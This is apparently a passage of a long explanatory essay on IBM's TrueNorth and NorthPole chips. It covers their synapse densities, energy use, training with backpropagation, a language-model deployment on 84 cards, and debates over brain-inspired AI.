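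One-bit synapses are compact but limit what a network can do. Each neuron has only four weights, one for each type of line, so all its active synapses with lines of the same type have the same strength. Diehl and colleagues got around this by giving each input four lines. This allowed 16 strengths per connection, but it took four synapses per connection and an extra core to copy the incoming spikes.

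Their network predicted how happy people would rate a word. Before they simplified it, its predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings. Limiting its synapses to 16 levels of strength reduced the correlation to 0.41. Switching to spiking neurons then reduced it only slightly, to 0.39, provided the network had a full second to respond.

### How far TrueNorth fell short

Merolla, Arthur and Alvarez-Icaza introduced the chip in *Science*. It had one million neurons, 256 million synapses and 5.4 billion transistors, and used 63 milliwatts while processing video. Akopyan (2015) reports 65 milliwatts, and Modha's post reports 70. Samsung made the chip in ordinary silicon with its 28-nanometre process. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (Indiveri and Liu, 2015) gives the chip's area as 4.3 square centimetres, which can be compared with the 2011 target.

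| | Target per cm² | TrueNorth, whole chip | TrueNorth per cm² | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 million | 1 million | 0.23 million | about 4 times |
| Synapses | 10 billion | 256 million | 60 million | about 170 times |

Counting only the area of the cores hardly changes the result. *Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018) gives the size of each core as 240 by 390 micrometres, which works out to about 70 million synapses per square centimetre.

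Most of the shortfall in synapses comes from the number per neuron, which is 256 in TrueNorth, while the target implied 10,000, about 39 times as many. The size of the chip accounts for the remaining factor of about four. A larger grid would have given each neuron more synapses, but in SRAM it would have taken up much more silicon. Indiveri and Liu add that synapses an application does not need still occupy space on the chip, whereas a brain removes unused ones.

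In his 2014 post, Modha wrote that TrueNorth met DARPA's metric of a one-million-neuron processor. This is consistent with the table, because the metric as he stated it specifies only the number of neurons, not the chip's size or its number of synapses. He added that IBM had originally committed to only 1,024 cores, or about 262,000 neurons, and that in November 2011 his team decided to build four times as many. His post does not mention the target of 10 billion synapses per square centimetre.

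DARPA set a broader goal in its programme summary, which calls for low-power computers "that scale to biological levels" but gives no density. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) praises TrueNorth but acknowledges that it has orders of magnitude fewer synapses than a brain. IBM scaled up by joining chips together. By August 2014 it had built systems with 16 million neurons and 4 billion synapses, less than half the number of synapses that the article had promised for a single square centimetre.

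### A chip that could not learn

DARPA's original call for proposals also asked for learning. A passage reproduced in Modha (2008), in *SyNAPSE*, contrasts machines that depend on human-written algorithms with brains, which learn the important features of their surroundings automatically. The words "Adaptive Plastic" in the programme's name refer to the same ability. TrueNorth cannot learn, because its synapses stay as the user sets them, so another computer has to train the network first. Modha wrote in 2014 that his group envisioned adding plasticity to the cores later, but he did not explain why it had left this out after its own test chip had shown a way to include it. By 2019 the description had changed to match the chip. The abstract in Modha (2019), in *IEEE Computer Cover Feature — TrueNorth*, calls it an "inference engine", meaning that it runs already trained networks.

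Indiveri and Liu argue that without plasticity TrueNorth cannot form memories as it runs, and therefore only partly solves the von Neumann bottleneck. The chip keeps synapses beside the neurons that use them while it runs a network, but an ordinary computer trains that network, and during training the synapses' strengths still pass back and forth between memory and processor. The chip was also of little use for studying how brains learn, although Modha and his co-authors had written that understanding plasticity could be crucial to understanding cognition.

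Learning was possible in ordinary silicon, though at a smaller scale. Intel's Loihi chip of 2018 has about 130,000 neurons and 130 million synapses, and it can adjust the synapses using several rules that users program. Rajendran and colleagues report that it uses slightly less energy per synaptic operation than TrueNorth. But Intel used a newer 14-nanometre process, so IBM might have had to give up some neurons or synapses to include learning in 2014.

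### Energy

TrueNorth's clearest success was its low power consumption. Its power per square centimetre is about a thousandth of a typical processor's. Each core keeps its synapses in its own memory, so data travels only a short distance, and most circuits work only when there are spikes to process. The circuits that process spikes run without a clock, but Indiveri and Liu note that a global clock still marks the start of each millisecond, so Modha's statement that the chip has no clock is only partly true.

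Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone* reports that TrueNorth used 176,000 times less energy than a general-purpose microprocessor in a test of recognising people, cyclists and other objects on video. But the microprocessor was simulating the same kind of network, which is an inefficient way for it to recognise objects. DARPA reported that TrueNorth used about 100 times less energy than the best traditional systems on pattern-recognition benchmarks. This figure is a better guide to what a user would gain, and it is still a large saving for a battery-powered robot or sensor. Rajendran and colleagues describe a later demonstration in which a TrueNorth system with a special camera recognised hand gestures in about a tenth of a second, using less than 200 milliwatts.

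The chip also narrowed the gap in power use between computers and the brain, which Modha and his co-authors had called the bad news. Modha estimated that a conventional computer would need 12 gigawatts to run IBM's Compass simulation of 100 trillion synapses in real time. A human brain uses about 20 watts. He planned a rack of 4,096 TrueNorth chips that would have one trillion synapses and use about 4 kilowatts. A hundred such racks would have as many synapses as the simulation and use about 400 kilowatts, 30,000 times less than the conventional computer. That is still 20,000 times what a brain uses, and 400 times the one kilowatt that IBM and its partners had set as their ultimate goal for a machine with that many synapses.

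## The missing brain algorithms and the turn to deep learning

Even a hundred racks of TrueNorth chips would have needed an algorithm to run. Modha and his co-authors hoped to find it in the brain. They were looking for the canonical microcircuit, the plasticity rules that adapt it to its work, and a mathematical theory of how the mind arises from the brain. Neuroscientists have since learned a good deal about the circuit and less about the rules, but they have no accepted theory.

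### The circuit and its learning rules

The most detailed evidence about the circuit comes from MICrONS, a programme with much the same aim as Modha's. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for it in the hope that algorithms from the cortex would improve machine learning. The MICrONS Consortium published its main results in *Nature* in April 2025. They recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then sliced the same cubic millimetre of visual cortex and imaged it with electron microscopes. They reconstructed more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses.

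The wiring follows rules. Zhuokun Ding and colleagues found that neurons with similar responses to images are more likely to connect to one another, both within a visual area and between areas. Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues traced the inhibitory neurons in a column of 1,352 cells and found that many of them connect selectively to particular types of excitatory neuron within a mixed population. Both results fit the idea that the cortex repeats a circuit. But the map covers only visual areas in one mouse, so it can't show whether areas that handle hearing or planning use the same circuit. A wiring diagram also doesn't show what the circuit computes.

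The "ugly news" of 2011 still holds, and the learning rules now look more complicated than they did then. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama watched individual synapses in mice that were learning a movement, and reported in *Science* in 2025 that a single neuron uses more than one rule. Synapses on some branches grew stronger when their neighbours were active at the same time, while those on other branches grew stronger when their activity coincided with the neuron's own spikes. The C2 simulator could not have represented this difference, because its point neurons have no branches.

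In his essay on IBM's TrueNorth chip, Modha wrote that the microcircuit hypothesis had inspired the design of the core, which the chip repeats 4,096 times. But the core has no layers, and any of its input lines can reach any of its neurons, so it is not a model of the cortical circuit.

### LeCun's objection

Without an algorithm from the brain, IBM's group designed separate networks for particular tasks in 2012 and 2013, the kind of piecemeal solutions that "Cognitive Computing" had aimed to avoid. In the same years, convolutional networks were transforming computer vision. A convolutional network passes small filters across an image, so it can detect a feature such as an edge wherever it appears. Later layers combine the results into larger patterns. The network learns its filters from labelled examples by backpropagation, so the designer does not have to choose them.

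Yann LeCun, who had pioneered these networks and directed AI research at Facebook, criticised TrueNorth when IBM presented it in August 2014. He wrote on Facebook that spiking networks of its kind had never come close to the accuracy of the best convolutional networks. In an email to journalists, he said IBM's demonstration, in which the chip detected pedestrians and cars, "won't impress anyone in computer vision or machine learning" (Markoff, 2014, *A New Computer Chip Functions Like a Brain, IBM Says*).

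Terrence Sejnowski, whose case for studying the brain was quoted in the 2011 article, defended the chip. He told Markoff that it was "like the first transistor" and would need many generations to compete, but that it would then fit into mobile phones, while graphics processors (GPUs) never would. Phones got special chips for neural networks a few years later, but those chips do not use spikes.

LeCun's objection had a technical basis. Conventional networks typically stored each weight with 32 bits of precision, while a TrueNorth synapse is either on or off. An early IBM method set synapses at random, switching one on with a probability of 30 percent to represent a weight of 0.3, so that the average over many copies of the network was about right. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2016) tested this method in *A New Learning Method for Inference Accuracy, Core Occupation, and Performance Co-optimization*.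 Their small network recognised 95.27 percent of handwritten digits on an ordinary computer but only 90.04 percent on TrueNorth. Averaging 16 copies raised accuracy to 94.63 percent but took 64 cores instead of four.

### Training TrueNorth with backpropagation

IBM's group responded to LeCun by adopting his method, convolutional networks. In *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (2016), which also appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Esser, Merolla and colleagues trained these networks to fit the chip.

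Backpropagation runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error at the output. It then works backwards to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. TrueNorth made this difficult in two ways. Its neurons output only 0 or 1, switching at a threshold, so a small change in a neuron's input usually had no effect on its output. The networks' weights could only be −1, 0 or 1, so they could not change slightly.

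For the neurons, Esser and colleagues pretended during training that the output had a slope:

slope = max(0, 1 − |r|)

Here r is the neuron's normalised input, and the neuron fires if r is zero or more. The slope is 1 at the threshold, 0.6 when r is 0.4 above or below it, and 0 when r is more than 1 away. Training therefore mainly adjusts the neurons that were close to changing their output.

They kept a hidden, high-precision version of each weight, which backpropagation adjusted. The weight on the chip changes from 0 to 1 when the hidden value rises to 0.6, and changes back only when the hidden value falls to 0.4. The gap stops a weight from flipping back and forth after every small adjustment.

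The group did all this training on ordinary GPUs, then loaded the finished weights onto the chip. In a guest post on Modha's website, Esser (2016) wrote that the group had found "to our great surprise and relief" that deep networks tolerate low precision very well.

The timing of spikes carried no information in these networks, although the group had chosen to simulate spikes in 2011 partly because their timing might matter. Each neuron's stored value returned to zero after every time step, so the chip could classify a new image at each step, and a spike represented only a 1. The neurons therefore behaved like the simple threshold units of early artificial networks.

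Esser and colleagues tested the method on eight image and sound datasets. They used real hardware to run the networks that fit on one chip, and simulated the larger ones, which needed up to eight chips.

| Task | Best other method | TrueNorth, best | TrueNorth, one chip | Items per second, one chip | Milliwatts, one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 91.73% | 89.32% | 83.41% | 1,249 | 204 |
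| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 65.43% | 65.48% | 55.64% | 1,526 | 208 |
| House numbers | 98.08% | 97.46% | 96.66% | 2,526 | 257 |
| Traffic signs | 99.46% | 97.21% | 96.50% | 1,615 | 201 |
| Company logos | 93.70% | 90.39% | 85.70% | 1,775 | 172 |
| Speech present or absent | 95.00% | 97.00% | 95.42% | 1,539 | 26 |
| Speech sounds, boundaries given | 83.30% | 81.96% | 79.16% | 2,610 | 143 |
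| Speech sounds, no boundaries | 72.10% | 73.46% | 71.17% | 2,107 | 166 |

These results largely answered LeCun's objection for small problems. With enough chips, TrueNorth came within about three percentage points of the best other method on every task and beat it on three. But a single chip made twice as many errors as the best network on CIFAR-10 and was eight to ten points behind on three of the tasks. The comparison also left out methods that usually improve accuracy by adding altered copies of the images to the training set. The power figures cover only the chip, not the step that turns pixels into spikes.

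Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told IEEE Spectrum in 2017, in *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity*, that neuromorphic chips were "nowhere close on accuracy" and that their energy advantage disappeared once accuracy was taken into account. Nvidia sold the competing chips, but the published comparisons did not refute him. TOP500's *IBM Finds Killer App for TrueNorth Neuromorphic Chip* compared TrueNorth, which classified about 6,100 CIFAR-10 images per second per watt, with an Nvidia Tesla P4, which classified about 160. But the P4 was running AlexNet, a network for images with roughly 50 times as many pixels, so the difference in image size could account for the whole 38-fold gap.

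### NorthPole

IBM's next chip dropped spikes altogether. Modha and colleagues presented NorthPole in *Science* in October 2023. It has 256 cores, each with its own memory and computing units, and it runs one layer of a trained network as follows:

1. Before the run, a host computer loads the network's weights into the cores' memories as whole numbers of 8, 4 or 2 bits.
2. The layer's inputs, which are also low-precision numbers, travel to the cores over the chip's internal wiring.
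3. Each core multiplies the inputs by the weights in its own memory and adds up the products.
4. The core applies the network's activation function, which is the rule that turns a sum into a neuron's output, and rounds the result to a few bits.
5. The results go to the cores that need them for the next layer.

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. If each step represents 0.1, the chip stores a weight of 0.37 as 4, which represents 0.4. Engineers train the network with this rounding in place so that its other weights can compensate for the errors.

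NorthPole saves energy mostly by keeping the network's weights beside its computing units throughout, so that only the network's inputs and outputs cross the edge of the chip. A GPU repeatedly fetches the weights from separate memory chips, which is the von Neumann bottleneck again. NorthPole has 192 megabytes of core memory and another 32 megabytes for data on its way in or out (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*). It kept TrueNorth's array of cores with local memory, but not its spikes, one-bit synapses or one-millisecond steps.

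For the *Science* paper, the group ran ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network for classifying photographs, and compared NorthPole with Nvidia's V100, a GPU made with a similar 12-nanometre process. NorthPole classified 25 times as many images per joule and five times as many per second per transistor, and its latency was 22 times lower. The similar processes make this a good test of the architecture, but it is less useful to buyers because the V100 was six years old by then. The group reported that NorthPole also beat chips made with newer processes.

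### A language model on 84 cards

Language models are much larger than image classifiers. DeBole and colleagues built a system to run Granite-3.3-8b-instruct, an IBM model with 8 billion weights. At 4 bits each, the weights take 4 gigabytes, about 21 times the core memory of one NorthPole chip, so the group spread the model over 84 cards with one chip each. The model has 40 layers, and each layer has an attention part, which relates a token (a word or piece of a word) to earlier ones, and a part that processes each token separately. Each part has its own card, for a total of 80, and the last four cards produce the scores for the next token.

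The 84 cards have 16.1 gigabytes of core memory, four times what the weights need. Much of the rest holds the context, which is what the model has stored about the conversation so far. For every token, each of Granite's layers stores 2,048 one-byte numbers. With 28 users and 2,048 tokens per user, the context takes 28 × 2,048 × 2,048 bytes, or 117 megabytes, on each attention card. Doubling the tokens per user would raise this to 235 megabytes, more than a card's cores can hold, so the system serves only 14 users with 4,096 tokens each.

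Each user gets a new token every 2.8 milliseconds, so one copy of the model produces about 10,000 tokens per second for its 28 users. A rack of 288 cards runs three copies. DeBole and colleagues measured 10 kilowatts for one copy and extrapolated to 30 for the rack, or about one joule per token. The servers that hold the cards use more than a third of this power even when idle. On 19 benchmarks, the low-precision model averaged 56.8, against 56.4 for the original. Reaching that score took two weeks of further training on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, so NorthPole still depended on conventional hardware for learning.

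Modha states that NorthPole is 70 times as energy-efficient as recent GPUs on language models at the same latency, the delay before each token. This comparison favors NorthPole because it requires a very short delay, and GPUs are most efficient when they process many requests together, which makes each user wait longer. The advantage is real for applications that need fast answers, but it is probably much smaller for those that can wait.

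Memory is the main limit. A context of 2,048 tokens is about 1,500 English words, including the question and the answer. Granite can handle about 128,000 tokens, but one conversation of that length would need 268 megabytes per layer. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with 120 billion weights, would take 440 cards in two racks. A model with a trillion weights would need about 2,600 cards, or nine racks, for the weights alone. They argue that small models are enough for many business tasks, and the system makes most sense if they are right.

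By then the project had moved far from its original method. In 2011 neuroscience had been the reason to expect an answer at all. Discussing the group's work on NorthPole in *PNAS*, Modha (2025) said, "We are driven not so much by neuroscience", and named the mathematical potential of the architecture as the stronger motive.

The rack was still a research prototype in November 2025. In June 2026 Modha linked to a report that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had flight-tested IBM's AI processor. He left IBM in July and started a company in August (Modha, 2026). In his farewell post, he described the group's achievement as new principles of computer architecture for AI inference and did not mention the brain's core algorithms.

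### Brain research and today's leading AI

Most of the leading AI systems of 2026 are based on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers train transformers by backpropagation to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, then train them further on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers. The units in these networks exchange numbers rather than spikes, and their designers did not work from a map of the cortex.

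Yet one design, trained in much the same way, now handles text, images and sound. This is closer to the article's goal of a single universal mechanism than anything brain simulation has produced. It also counts against the article's argument for starting with biology, because engineers found a good design by trying many on real tasks and enlarging those that worked.

In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) said that engineers should draw inspiration from the brain but not copy it. He compared copying it to the work of Clément Ader, who modelled an aeroplane on a bat in the 1890s. He had earlier told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview excerpted in *Brains, real and metaphorical*, that deep learning is "very, very far from what the brain actually does".

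Research on brains and animal behavior has influenced machine learning. Convolutional networks descend partly from the neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima based on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's experiments on the visual cortex of cats. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, owes much to the study of how animals learn. In both cases, engineers needed only a fairly simple idea from experiments, which they developed without simulating a cortex.

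Engineers may still have more to learn from the brain. In another part of the same interview, reproduced in *Spectrum* (2015), LeCun said that brains were much better than machines at learning without labelled examples, and that artificial systems were therefore "missing some very basic principles of biological learning". Language models have since learned a great deal from unlabelled text, but they need far more of it than people do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train large models on trillions. Some of that difference may come from what evolution has built into the brain, and some from what children learn by seeing and acting. But if part of it comes from a better learning rule, neuroscientists could still find that rule, and engineers would have good reason to use it.
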